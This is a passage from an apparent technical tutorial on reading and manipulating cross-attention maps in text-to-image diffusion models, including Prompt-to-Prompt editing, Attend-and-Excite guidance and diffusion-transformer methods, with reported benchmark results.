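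A large overlap between the maps of two objects that should be separate, though, suggests that the picture may not show both. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". Both objects appeared in 52 percent of the pictures when the nouns belonged to the same category, compared with 61 percent when they came from different categories. The maps overlapped by an average of 46.7 percent for nouns from the same category and 22.9 percent for the others. Both objects appeared in 72 to 78 percent of pictures where the overlap was at most 40 percent, but in only 10 to 36 percent where it was 60 percent or more.

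A picture of a single giraffe can come with a bright patch for "zebra" on the giraffe. The patch accurately records attention weights, but a reader would be wrong to take it as the location of a zebra.

*Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) examines prompts in which one concept tends to suppress another. In 253 of 300 such prompts, the word for the dominant concept already had the highest attention in Stable Diffusion 1.4's low-resolution layers at the first denoising step. This is consistent with the idea that the stronger word dominates by taking attention from the weaker one, but another factor, such as a more distinctive vector, could cause both the higher attention and the dominance in the image. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the attention, as methods for raising a neglected word's attention do.

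The map for an adjective often extends well beyond the object the adjective describes. On average, over a third of an adjective's outlined area lay outside its noun's. For "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the scene. To test whether the map was wrong, Tang and colleagues changed "rusty" to "metallic" and "wooden", copying the first picture's attention maps to keep the layout fixed. The shed changed too, turning grey or wooden. The map had therefore shown the word's influence correctly, and the generator had wrongly applied the adjective to the whole scene. They show only a few such cases, but researchers have rarely changed a word and then checked the region its map had marked.

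### Words and image regions in one attention operation

Newer generators such as FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which puts the vectors for words and image regions into a single sequence and runs one attention operation over all of them. This changes a word map in two ways.

First, a word now competes for attention with image regions as well as with other words. A region can give 90 percent of its attention to other regions, leaving 10 percent for all the text. A dim patch on the map for "frog" may then mean only that the region was getting its information from other regions.

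A U-Net receives the same word vectors for the prompt at every layer. In a diffusion transformer, the words also attend to the image and each layer updates their vectors, so after a few layers the vector at the position of "frog" can contain much information from the image. The same kind of mixing between positions made the attention maps from BERT's later layers hard to interpret.

Attention sinks also occur in image generators. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports them in FLUX.1 and Z-Image at corners of the picture, at the boundary between text and image, and at certain fixed positions in the text. One text position was the strongest sink in 13 percent of FLUX.1's heads. Removing that position and two other sinks for the whole run lowered the average of four quality scores by only 0.6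 percent. A word at such a position could have a bright map for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) makes its maps without using raw attention weights. The user lists single-word concepts, such as "cat", "grass" and "sky", which need not be in the prompt. The method turns them into vectors and sends them through the transformer alongside the prompt, using the same learned matrices. The concept vectors attend to the image regions and to one another, but the image and the prompt do not attend to them, so the generated picture does not change.

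To make a map, ConceptAttention compares what the attention operation produced at each image region, $o_x$, with what it produced for each concept, $o_c$:

$$\phi(o_x,o_c)=\text{softmax}(o_x\,o_c^{T})$$

A region whose output vector closely matches that of "cat" gets a high share for "cat", and its shares across all listed concepts sum to 1. The final map averages these shares over several layers. The outputs are sums of value vectors multiplied by attention weights, so they include the value vectors, which a map of weights leaves out. Bae, Jo and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also looked at what the heads write into the image instead of where they attend, and found that concepts occupy a small number of directions in what the heads write.

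Helbling and colleagues added noise to photographs and ran them through the model to test the method. The table gives the average IoU in percent. ImageNet-Segmentation has one main object per photograph, and PascalVOC comes in versions with one class or several.

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
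| Attention weights in Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention in Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

Flux's attention weights did slightly worse than DAAM on photographs with one object, so the newer kind of generator does not by itself give better maps. The improvement came from reading the attention outputs instead of the weights. Comparing value vectors alone reached less than 30 percent on ImageNet-Segmentation, so neither the weights nor the value vectors are enough on their own. Reading outputs helps most on photographs with several classes, where a map has to tell objects apart as well as separate them from the background.

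For photographs with one object, every method received the object's name in advance. The scores therefore measure how well a method finds an object known to be present, as Tang and colleagues' scores did.

### Whether the word put the object there

ConceptAttention also shows why an accurate patch is not evidence that the word caused that part of the image. Its concept vectors cannot affect the image, and the photographs existed before the model saw any word, yet the map for "dog" can trace the dog almost perfectly.

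In an ordinary run the prompt does influence the picture, but perhaps not through the weights on the map. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen-Image, which wraps each prompt in a fixed chat template before encoding it. Five template tokens after the prompt stay in the sequence. On short prompts of about eight tokens, 19 percent of the attention from image regions went to these five tokens and only 4.6 percent to the whole prompt. On prompts ten times as long, the prompt received more in total, but each template token still got about seven times as much as a prompt token.

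To find out which heads determined the object, they ran the model on "An apple" and "A banana" and copied the queries, keys and values of more and more heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they began with the heads that attended most to the prompt, the picture drifted toward a portrait of a person, which this model generates without a prompt, instead of becoming a banana. When they began with the heads that attended least, copying about 18 percent of the 1,440 heads was enough to produce a banana.

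Another test blocked chosen attention paths. The apple remained when the template tokens could not attend to the prompt, but disappeared within the first two layers when they could not attend to the image. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the first layer copies the prompt's meaning into the image regions, the template tokens pick it up from those regions in the second layer, and later layers get it mostly from the template tokens.

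These experiments used a single denoising step, but a test on full runs gives similar results. Li, Li and colleagues switched off 288 heads for the last 80 percent of the steps and measured how often the pictures matched their prompts on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, colors and positions. The score fell from 76.1 to 75.5 when they removed the heads that attended most to the prompt, to 69.6 for the heads that attended most to the template, and to 51.3 for random heads. They left the early steps alone because those determine the object's identity, so the test doesn't show that the heads that attend most to the prompt are unnecessary in the early steps.

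If this account is right, the word "apple" causes Qwen-Image to draw the apple, but mostly through the first layer. A map that adds up attention weights from all layers and steps therefore consists largely of weights that hardly affect the apple, even if it traces the fruit correctly. This may not hold for Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which has no template tokens and whose image regions can get information about the prompt only through cross-attention.

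Removing a word from the prompt is a direct test of whether it mattered. Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, record each word's map in Stable Diffusion, remove one word, and generate again with the same seed, so both runs start from identical noise. If removing "frog" empties the bench but leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, the word caused the frog and its map marked the right place.

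The comparison is rarely that clean. Tang and colleagues decided against building maps from prompt changes such as removing a word, because even minor changes gave significantly different images in their pilot experiments. A change outside the patch might therefore come from the word's influence there or from the run taking a different course, and one pair of pictures is not enough to tell which. Repeating the removal with many seeds would help. Removing a word also changes the vectors of the remaining words, because the text encoder mixes words together, so the comparison measures the word's whole effect on the picture, including the part that passes through other words' maps.

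Maliha and Hougen also compute a "spike score" for each head, which measures how much the head's distribution of attention among the words shifts after the removal. The score identifies the heads that react to a word, but one would still have to block those heads to learn whether the picture depends on their reaction.

### Predicting a bad picture from early maps

Early maps can also predict how good the finished picture will be. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that takes the cross-attention maps of all the words from an early step and predicts the finished picture's score on ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences. They trained it on pictures from 15,000 captions and tested it on another 5,000. The table gives the network's AUROC for telling pictures in the better half from those in the worse half, depending on which of the 25 steps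 the maps came from.

| Step | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The maps predict poorly at the first step but well after a fifth of the run. The step 1 figures are a little odd, since Stable Diffusion XL has a near-chance AUROC but a rank correlation of 0.49 between predicted and actual scores. Cui and colleagues chose test pictures that cover a wide range of quality, which makes good and bad ones easier to tell apart than in everyday use.

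The probe predicts the quality of the whole picture. The claim that a word's early map predicts whether its own object will be missing or malformed rests on examples. In one, the model left out the building blocks in the prompt, and the map for those words at step 5 was faint and scattered, while the maps for successful objects in another picture were compact. But compact maps can also occur in failures. When the model drew fewer objects than the prompt specified, attention typically collapsed onto a single region. The probe's accuracy fell by about 10 percent when it received only the maps of certain kinds of words, such as nouns and adjectives, so it seems to use the prompt as a whole.

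Some of the probe's success could come from recognizing difficult prompts, which tend to give worse pictures whatever the seed. Comparing seeds for the same prompt rules this out. Cui and colleagues ran ten seeds for a few steps each, finished only the one with the best predicted score, and compared it with a random seed. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 on Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 on FLUX.1. A separate measure of how well the picture matches the prompt, which the probe was not trained on, rose from 28.31 to 30.14 on Stable Diffusion XL and barely changed on FLUX.1 (31.37 to 31.41). The maps therefore contain information about how a particular run will turn out, though on FLUX.1 the practical gain was mostly in time, since the method took 43 seconds and finishing all ten pictures took 147.

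Choosing among seeds does not alter the maps that the generator computes for each one. The probe was trained only on such unaltered maps, so its scores may not be reliable when someone adjusts the latent until the maps look compact.

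## Editing an image by copying its attention maps: Prompt-to-Prompt

Changing one word of a prompt usually changes the whole picture, even if the generator starts from the same noise. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a lemon cake. Replacing "lemon" with "pumpkin" while keeping the same noise produced a cake of a completely different shape. When the new run also used the cross-attention maps from the original run, the cake kept its shape and background, and the lemons in the corner turned into pumpkins.

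### Two runs from the same noise

Prompt-to-Prompt generates both pictures side by side:

1. Both runs start from the same noise.
2. At each denoising step, the program runs the source prompt normally and saves its cross-attention maps, separately for each head.
3. It runs the edited prompt on the edited picture's latent and gets a second set of maps.
4. It combines the two sets by a rule that depends on the edit, and repeats the edited step with the combined maps. The value vectors still come from the edited prompt.

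For a word swap, such as "a big red bicycle" to "a big red car", the rule is to use the source maps early on and the edited run's own maps later. If $M_t$ is a source map, $M_t^*$ the edited run's own map and $\tau$ the cut-off, the edited run uses

$$\hat M_t=\begin{cases}M_t & \text{if } t\ge\tau\\ M_t^* & \text{if } t<\tau\end{cases}$$

The step number $t$ counts down to 1, so the early steps have high numbers. Suppose one region of the source picture has an attention weight of 0.7 on "bicycle". The same region of the edited picture then has a weight of 0.7 on "car", and the layer adds 0.7 times the value vector of "car" instead of that of "bicycle". After the cut-off, the network computes its own attention weights for "car".

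If the user adds a phrase, as in "children drawing of a castle next to a river", the program copies the maps of the words that both prompts share, and the new words keep their own. It can also copy the map of a single word. Hertz and colleagues did this to keep a butterfly in place while they changed what it was sitting on. The third kind of edit, reweighting, changes how strongly a word affects the picture by multiplying the word's map by a number $c$ between −2 and 2. This can make "a fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy.

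### Layout against shape

Hertz and colleagues repeated the swap from bicycle to car, each time copying the maps for a different number of steps, from none to all. Without copying, the car appeared in an unrelated picture. Copying the maps for more steps preserved more of the original picture, but copying them for all steps produced a bicycle instead of a car.

The cut-off works because the early steps determine the composition. Copying the attention maps only in those steps keeps the layout and lets the later steps give the car its own shape. The user has to choose the cut-off for each edit, because a pumpkin cake can have the same outline as a lemon cake, but a car needs a different outline from a bicycle.

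In these comparisons, the noise and the edited prompt stay the same and only the maps differ, so any change in the picture comes from the maps. Hertz and colleagues demonstrate the effect on Google's Imagen model with examples instead of measurements. They also mention that the maps control fine details poorly because their resolution is low, and that the method cannot move an object to another part of the picture.

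### What the copied map records

Until the cut-off, the map labelled "car" is a copy of the bicycle's map, which the network computed by matching the bicycle picture's queries to the key for "bicycle". The copied map only sets where the layer adds the "car" vector, so it isn't evidence about the car.

The map would be the same if the new word were "scooter" or "elephant", and whether the edit succeeded or failed. When the map is copied throughout generation, the heatmap for "car" covers a bicycle. To find out whether a car is there, one has to look at the finished picture or run a separate object detector on it.

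The map the program discards in step 4 is more informative, because the network computed it from the key for "car" and the edited picture's current latent. Someone who wanted to monitor the edit could save it. It would still differ from the ordinary word maps that DAAM collects, because the copied maps have already shaped the latent.

Reweighting also means the attention weights are no longer shares, because they don't add up to 1. Suppose a region gives 0.4 of its attention to "fluffy" and 0.6 to the other words. With $c=2$, the weights add up to 1.4. With $c=-2$, they add up to −0.2, and the layer subtracts the "fluffy" vector. Unlike PASTA, Prompt-to-Prompt does not rescale the weights afterwards, so the other words keep their full weight. The rule for added phrases can also push the total above 1, because it adds the new words' weights to a set that already summed to about 1.

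A reader may not notice any of this on a heatmap. If the brightest point always has the same color, a map multiplied by 2 or by 0.1 looks exactly like the original. DAAM's outline would also stay the same.

### Color and category in the maps

Copying a map is supposed to transfer the layout and nothing else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* by training small classifiers to recognize a word from its map. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a red car" and "a tiger standing in the park", using ten colors, ten animals and 200 seeds for each, and averaged the maps over the denoising steps. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent, averaged over the categories and the model's 16 layers. Guessing would give 10 percent.

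| Map | Property to recognize | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, animal word | Animal | 94 |
| Cross-attention, color word | Color | 86–87 |
| Cross-attention, color word, trained on cars and tested on other objects | Color | 49 |
| Cross-attention, the word "car" | Color | 32 |
| Cross-attention, the word "a" | Color | 12 |
| Self-attention | Animal | 40 |
| Self-attention | Color | 13 |

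Liu and colleagues conclude that a cross-attention map holds features of its word as well as weights, and that this explains why some edits fail. When they copied the cross-attention maps in every layer, a dog turned only partly into a rabbit and a black car did not become coral. Both edits worked when they did not copy these maps. In another test, Prompt-to-Prompt tended to leave white cars white, and giraffes and tigers made from a picture of a sheep still looked partly like sheep.

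The failed edits are evidence that copying can carry over too much, but the classifiers don't establish how. The network computes each map from the word's key, so each word probably leaves a recognizable pattern in its map, perhaps only in the map's overall brightness. If "black" needs little weight to make a car black, its map will be dim, and "coral" may get too little weight when it is given that map. The edit would then fail even though the map doesn't encode the color black. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but overwriting the attention weights of trained text classifiers caused a similar mismatch.

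Their other examples also fit poorly with the idea that the cross-attention maps hold on to the old object. Liu and colleagues copied different kinds of maps while changing a dog to a leopard and a blue car to a brown one:

- With only the cross-attention maps copied, the dog became a leopard with some resemblance to the dog, and the car turned brown. The grass behind the animal and the structure of the car changed too.
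- With both kinds copied, the leopard kept features of the dog and the car stayed blue, especially when the copying covered all layers.
- With only the self-attention maps copied, in all layers and for 90 percent of the steps, the result was almost the original picture of the dog.

Copying the maps from which a classifier identified the animal with 94 percent accuracy let the animal change, while copying the maps that gave 40 percent accuracy preserved it. These are single examples, but they are a reason not to use a classifier's accuracy to predict what copying will transfer. A self-attention map records which regions of an image take information from which others, and this can preserve the picture's structure even if a small classifier cannot identify the animal from the map.

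Liu and colleagues' own editing method copies only self-attention maps, which works best in layers 4 to 14 and for 40 to 80 percent of the steps. They scored it and Prompt-to-Prompt on whether the picture changes in the same direction as the text. On photographs of cars, where most edits changed the color, their method scored 0.261 and Prompt-to-Prompt 0.229. On photographs of various objects, the scores were close, at 0.247 and 0.243 respectively.

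### Penalizing the distance instead of copying

Parmar, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation*, introduced a softer version called pix2pix-zero. It lets the edited run compute its own maps but pulls them toward the source maps. At each step it measures the distance between the two,

$$L=\lVert M_t^{\text{edit}}-M_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert_2,$$

and uses guidance to reduce $L$. The new word's map comes from its own key, so it can depart from the old outline where the new object doesn't fit. But the program has pushed the latent toward a match, so a close match between the maps is no evidence that the picture kept its structure.

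Parmar and colleagues therefore compared the finished pictures. They edited photographs, which requires an extra step called inversion, a search for noise from which the model would reproduce the photograph. They counted an edit as successful if the result matched the new text better than the old one according to CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures and texts match. The other columns show how much the background's appearance and the picture's structure changed, and lower is better for both.

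| Edit and method | Successful edits | Background difference | Structure difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat to dog, Prompt-to-Prompt | 66.0% | 0.269 | 0.080 |
| Cat to dog, pix2pix-zero without the map loss | 100% | 0.274 | 0.095 |
| Cat to dog, pix2pix-zero | 92.4% | 0.182 | 0.044 |
| Horse to zebra, Prompt-to-Prompt | 18.4% | 0.261 | 0.095 |
| Horse to zebra, pix2pix-zero without the map loss | 97.6% | 0.290 | 0.130 |
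| Horse to zebra, pix2pix-zero | 75.2% | 0.194 | 0.066 |

The map loss roughly halved the structure difference in both tasks, so making the maps more similar did preserve the picture, but fewer edits succeeded. For adding glasses to a cat, though, the same loss raised the success rate from 20.8 to 71.2 percent.

The comparison with Prompt-to-Prompt is less conclusive, because the two methods also differ in how they invert the photograph and change the text. Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, list results for both methods on PIE-Bench, a set of 700 edits, with a basic and an improved inversion:

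| Method and inversion | Structure difference | Background difference | Match with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt, basic | 0.070 | 0.208 | 25.31 |
| pix2pix-zero, basic | 0.062 | 0.172 | 23.07 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt, improved | 0.011 | 0.054 | 25.34 |
| pix2pix-zero, improved | 0.050 | 0.138 | 23.64 |

Pix2pix-zero preserved the photograph slightly better with the basic inversion, as Parmar and colleagues had found. With the improved inversion, Prompt-to-Prompt preserved it far better and also matched the new prompt more closely. Much of Prompt-to-Prompt's apparent weakness on photographs had come from poor starting noise, because copied maps can hardly preserve a photograph that the source run fails to reproduce.

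### Copying queries and keys in diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers process words and image regions in one attention operation, so there is no separate cross-attention map to copy. Shin and colleagues tried copying the whole attention map in Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.1. This can work when the two prompts are alike but goes wrong when their tokens don't line up. For example, one of the text encoders splits "panda" into three tokens but keeps "dragon" as one. If the edit replaces "panda" with "dragon", the copied weight for "riding" lands on the token two places after it.

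Their solution is to copy the queries and keys of the image regions for the first 20 percent of the steps and leave everything that belongs to the text unchanged. The scores between regions then come from the source picture and preserve its layout. For the words, the network multiplies the source picture's queries by the new prompt's keys, so the map for "car" is newly computed rather than copied from "bicycle". It shows which parts of the bicycle picture best match "car", but still not where the car is in the edited picture.

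On 60 edits with Flux.1, copying attention maps kept much more of the source picture than rerunning the new prompt from the same noise. The visual difference between the source and the edited picture fell from 0.579 to 0.369, while the match with the new prompt fell only from 0.359 to 0.339. A simpler method is to switch prompts after the first fifth of the steps without copying anything. It kept even more of the source (a difference of 0.251) but followed the new prompt less well (a match of 0.311).

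*QK-Edit* (2026) uses the same replacement for the first 30 percent of the steps in FLUX and the first 20 percent in the video generator HunyuanVideo. It reports that methods made for the older U-Nets give poor results when applied directly to the parts of the joint map, though its evidence is mainly example pictures. On PIE-Bench, it scored higher than four other editing methods, not including Prompt-to-Prompt, for preserving structure (0.776, against 0.769 for the next best) and for matching the prompt.

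The joint map also contains the attention from words to the image. *QK-Edit* found that setting this part to zero made almost no difference in FLUX, while removing the attention from image regions to words made the picture fail. But in Qwen-Image, the apple disappeared when the template tokens could not attend to the image, so which part of the map is safe to change may depend on the model.

*ConsistEdit* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the text tokens unchanged, because changing them often made generation unstable. The method separates the region to edit from the rest of the image. To preserve structure inside that region, it copies queries and keys for as many steps as the user chooses. Outside the region, it also copies the value vectors, because colors often shifted when it copied only the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights.

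Both methods still use attention maps to determine where the edit should apply. Shin and colleagues save the word maps before the replacement, using the five layers that best located objects in a separate test. They turn these maps into a mask that protects the rest of the picture. Because they keep the maps they read separate from the ones they change, the mask does not simply repeat the copied layout.

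### Editors that receive the source picture

Copying attention maps is less necessary in many current editors, which are trained to take the source picture as input. *AttnRouter* (Li and Ye, 2026) studies Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, which processes 4,096 tokens for the new picture alongside 4,096 for the source. *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing* (2025) describes the same arrangement. Tokens for the new picture can attend directly to the source at every step, so the model has learned what to carry over.

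Li and Ye tested several older techniques on 100 edits. MasaCtrl, which copies keys and values from a separate run on the source picture, reduced the edited picture's similarity to the source from 0.557 to 0.311. They attribute this to the neutral prompt used in that run. Strengthening the text's keys and values, which they compare to reweighting in Prompt-to-Prompt, raised the similarity slightly, to 0.577. Blending 30 percent of the source picture's keys and values into those of the new picture, in layers 30 to 45 of 60, raised it to 0.585. The match with the instruction barely changed with either of these last two changes.

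Li and Ye ranked the techniques by the average of two scores, similarity to the source image and match with the instruction. The blend averaged 0.403 when applied in layers 30 to 45, compared with 0.388 for the unmodified editor. It averaged higher in the first 15 layers (0.489) and the last 15 (0.507), but in both cases the model returned near-copies of the source.

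## Changing an image until a word's attention rises: Attend-and-Excite

Prompt-to-Prompt can only copy attention maps from a picture that already has the right layout. If Stable Diffusion draws only a cat for the prompt "a cat and a frog", that picture doesn't exist. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adjusting the latent during generation until each chosen word has high attention somewhere in the picture. This is a form of guidance, so the network still computes every map itself. Generating a picture takes about 10 to 15 seconds, compared with under 6 for Stable Diffusion alone.

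### Pushing the most neglected word

Chefer and colleagues reasoned that an object can appear only if its word has a strong influence on some part of the picture. The user chooses the words, usually the nouns. At each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, the program does the following:

1. It runs the network on the current latent and averages the word maps from all heads in the layers that divide the picture into 16 × 16 regions.
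2. It removes the marker that opens the prompt, which always gets a lot of attention in Stable Diffusion, and applies the softmax again to the remaining words.
3. It smooths each chosen word's map, so that the value of a region also depends on its neighbors.
4. It finds the highest value, or peak, in each map and computes the loss from the word with the lowest peak.
5. It moves the latent one step in the direction that lowers the loss, then carries out the normal denoising step from there.

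If $A_s(x)$ is the smoothed map of word $s$ at region $x$, the loss is

$$L=\max_s\Big(1-\max_x A_s(x)\Big)$$

Suppose the peaks at step 10 are 0.8 for "cat" and 0.3 for "frog". Their losses are 0.2 and 0.7, so $L$ is the larger value, 0.7, and only "frog" affects it. The update changes the latent in the direction that most quickly raises attention to "frog" in the region where that attention is already highest.

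One update is often too little, so at three steps the program repeats it until every chosen word reaches a minimum peak. The minimum is 0.05 at the first step, 0.5 at step 10 and 0.8 at step 20. In the example, the program first raises "frog" to 0.5 and later to 0.8, level with "cat". It moves on after 20 repeats even if the peak is still too low, because too many updates make the picture incoherent. Single updates continue until step 25, so the final peak will be near 0.8 but may be above or below it.

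The high threshold also keeps the two animals apart. The shares in each region still sum to 1 after smoothing, so the two words can't both reach 0.8 in the same region. If attention to "frog" first rises where the cat is, the peak for "cat" may fall, and the next update then pushes attention to "cat" up instead.

Smoothing rules out an easy way to lower the loss without drawing the object. When Chefer and colleagues left it out, attention to "crown" in "a rabbit with a crown" became very high in a small spot on the rabbit's head, but no full crown appeared. With their smoothing, a region with a value of 1 surrounded by zeros drops to 0.62. For it to reach 0.8, its neighbors must average almost 0.5.

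A peak of 0.8 is the word's share of what remains after step 2, not 80 percent of the network's attention. Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu report in *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* that, in the middle layers of the U-Net, the opening marker gets at least about ten times as much attention as all the other tokens together.

Prompt-to-Prompt's reweighting can also strengthen a word, by multiplying its attention map. But this works only where the word already has attention, and a missing frog has no such region in the picture. Chefer and colleagues compared reweighting with Attend-and-Excite on 60 prompts and found that reweighting often left the missing object out.

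### When every peak is high

In an unguided run, a low peak can indicate that an object is missing. *D-Fusion* (2025) reports that when a picture contains no cat, the map for "cat" has no clearly highlighted area. Guidance removes this sign by raising the low peaks. The invented counts below illustrate the effect for 100 pictures of a cat and a frog generated without guidance and 100 generated with it, grouped by whether the peak for "frog" reached 0.5.

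| Invented example | Frog in the picture | No frog |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided, peak of 0.5 or more | 54 | 6 |
| Unguided, peak below 0.5 | 6 | 34 |
| Guided, peak of about 0.8 | 85 | 15 |
| Guided, peak below 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Without guidance, 34 of the 40 pictures with a low peak have no frog. As a high-or-low test, the peak has an AUROC of 0.875, with ties counted as half. Guidance raises the number of pictures with a frog from 60 to 85, but all 100 peaks are now high, and the AUROC drops to 0.5. A program that discards pictures with low peaks would have caught 34 of the 40 failures before guidance and would catch none of the 15 afterwards. This is a case of Goodhart's law in which the measure becomes useless because it no longer varies, even though the target improves. People often associate the law with a target that stops improving.

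Real peaks would vary a little. If two words had identical keys, for example, they would get equal attention in every region, so neither could rise above 0.5 however the program changed the latent. A peak that was still low when the repeats ran out would still warn that the object is likely to be missing. The number of repeats a picture needed might also be a warning. Chefer and colleagues tested neither idea.

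Even in unguided pictures, a high peak in a word's attention map doesn't guarantee that the object is present. In *Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues show a picture generated for "rusty tracks with an old train" that has tracks but no train. By the end of the run, the map for "train" was almost identical to the map for "tracks", so it had bright areas even though the picture had no train.

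### What the location of the patch can still show

The loss in Attend-and-Excite depends on the height of the attention peak, not its location, so it doesn't reward a patch for following the frog's outline. A "frog" patch that covers the frog in a guided picture is therefore still evidence that the map locates the object. The updates also stop halfway through the run, so they don't directly optimize the later maps. *D-Fusion* found that maps mark objects most precisely in the middle steps and then shift to details such as a cat's face. The maps from the steps just after the updates stop may therefore be the best ones to read.

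Where a word's attention falls is weak evidence of whether the object is in the image. The bright spot for "crown" was on the rabbit's head, where a crown belongs, but the image had no crown.

Chefer and colleagues go further and call the guided maps a faithful explanation. In their unguided example, the map for "frog" highlights irrelevant areas because the picture contains no frog. With guidance, the picture contains both animals and each map covers the right one. These few pictures are evidence that the maps match the animals' locations. Showing that the picture depended on the attention weights in those places would take an ablation.

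No published study seems to have measured how well attention maps match detected objects before and after guidance. Kim and colleagues did the first half of this comparison, using a question-answering model to sort unguided Stable Diffusion pictures into correct and faulty ones and comparing the maps at step 10. The two objects' maps tended to be less similar when both objects were present than when one was missing. The researchers' guidance method changes how similar the maps are, but they did not repeat the comparison on guided pictures.

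A full test would generate pictures from the same seeds with and without guidance and run an object detector on all of them. It would measure how well the peak separates pictures with a frog from those without one and, where there is a frog, how well the patch matches its outline. I expect guidance to weaken the separation much more than the match.

### Independent checks of the guided pictures

Since the peak can't show whether Attend-and-Excite worked, Chefer and colleagues evaluated the finished pictures. They used 276 prompts that each named two things, with 64 seeds per prompt. For one measure, a captioning model described each picture, and CLIP scored how similar the description was to the prompt. They also showed 65 people sets of pictures from four methods and asked which set best matched the prompt. The table includes only two of the four methods.

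| Prompt | Caption match, Stable Diffusion | Caption match, Attend-and-Excite | Votes, Stable Diffusion | Votes, Attend-and-Excite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two animals | 0.767 | 0.806 | 2.3% | 90.7% |
| Animal and object | 0.793 | 0.830 | 13.9% | 77.6% |
| Two objects | 0.765 | 0.811 | 5.7% | 77.2% |

The guidance did not use any of these measurements, and it did better on all of them. But the votes don't measure how often both things appeared. Each set contained four pictures, so a set with two correct pictures could win if the other methods' sets had none. Chefer and colleagues did not count objects with a detector.

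They also used CLIP to compare each picture directly with the name of its most neglected subject, such as "a frog". They report an improvement of at least 7 percent over Stable Diffusion for all three kinds of prompt. Kim and colleagues report smaller gains. In their results, both methods scored 0.26 for prompts with an animal and an object. Because the scores are rounded, the improvement could be at most 4 percent. For two objects, the score rose from 0.25 to 0.27.

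A merged object can also inflate this CLIP score. Chefer and colleagues give the example of a car shaped like a bird, which may score well for both "a car" and "a bird". They added the caption measure partly for this reason. Composable Diffusion, an older method that often blends its subjects, scored lowest on that measure.

Tong and colleagues tested Attend-and-Excite on 30 prompts in which one object strongly suggests another, as a train suggests tracks. A score comparing captions with prompts barely rose, from 75.74 to 75.97. This is weak evidence that the method failed, because the score hardly responds to large improvements. Tong and colleagues' own method reached only 76.35, although people rated its match with the prompt at 3.60 out of 5, compared with 1.86 for the original model. They did not ask people to rate Attend-and-Excite.

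Their second measure compares the generated pictures with a set of correct ones, and lower is better. Attend-and-Excite lowered the score from 291 to 276 overall, while their own method lowered it to 243. But on one pair of objects, Attend-and-Excite lowered it from 261 to 156, and their method only reached 171. Attend-and-Excite's success on related objects seems to depend a lot on the pair.

Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem*, argue that Attend-and-Excite targets the wrong property. They compared three possible causes of missing objects: low attention, attention spread too widely, and overlap between the maps of different objects. Overlap predicted missing objects best, which agrees with what Tang and colleagues found for pairs such as a giraffe and a zebra. They used guidance to push the centers of the objects'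 maps apart. Compared with the best earlier methods, this raised the rate at which the objects appeared by about 7 percent for prompts with two objects and more than 17 percent for prompts with three, but picture quality fell slightly. This guidance leaves the height of the peaks free to vary, but overlap could no longer be used to detect failures.

Raising attention can also harm a picture. Chefer and colleagues show distorted results for "a dog and a bear" and less realistic ones for an elephant with a sombrero, a combination rare in training data. Continuing the updates through all 50 steps added visible artifacts without putting more of the prompt into the picture.

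The loss can't correct the number of objects either, because a single area of high attention satisfies it even if the prompt asks for three frogs. Cui and colleagues found that when a model draws too many objects, the attention often breaks up into several weak spots. Strengthening the strongest spot would not remove the extra objects.

### Placing objects in a chosen region

Other methods use attention to control where an object appears. In *Directed Diffusion* (2023), the user draws a box for a word, and the program edits the word's map to place the object there. *Diffusion Self-Guidance for Controllable Image Generation* (2023) instead computes a loss from the maps. Guidance usually needs a separate model, trained on labeled data, to recognize the desired property in a noisy image. The generator's attention maps already contain information about an object's position and shape, so they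 can replace that model.

Endo (2023), in *Masked-Attention Diffusion Guidance for Spatially Controlling Text-to-Image Generation*, compared direct editing with guidance. In both versions the user draws an outline for each object. The direct version replaces the word's map with a constant inside the outline and zero outside it. The guided version adjusts the latent to lower the loss

$$L=-\sum_{x\,\in\,S}M(x)+0.5\sum_{x\,\notin\,S}M(x)$$

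where $M$ is the word's map and $S$ is the region inside the outline. This loss rewards attention inside the outline and penalizes it outside, but lets the network decide how to distribute it. Both versions work only in the first 30 percent of the steps.

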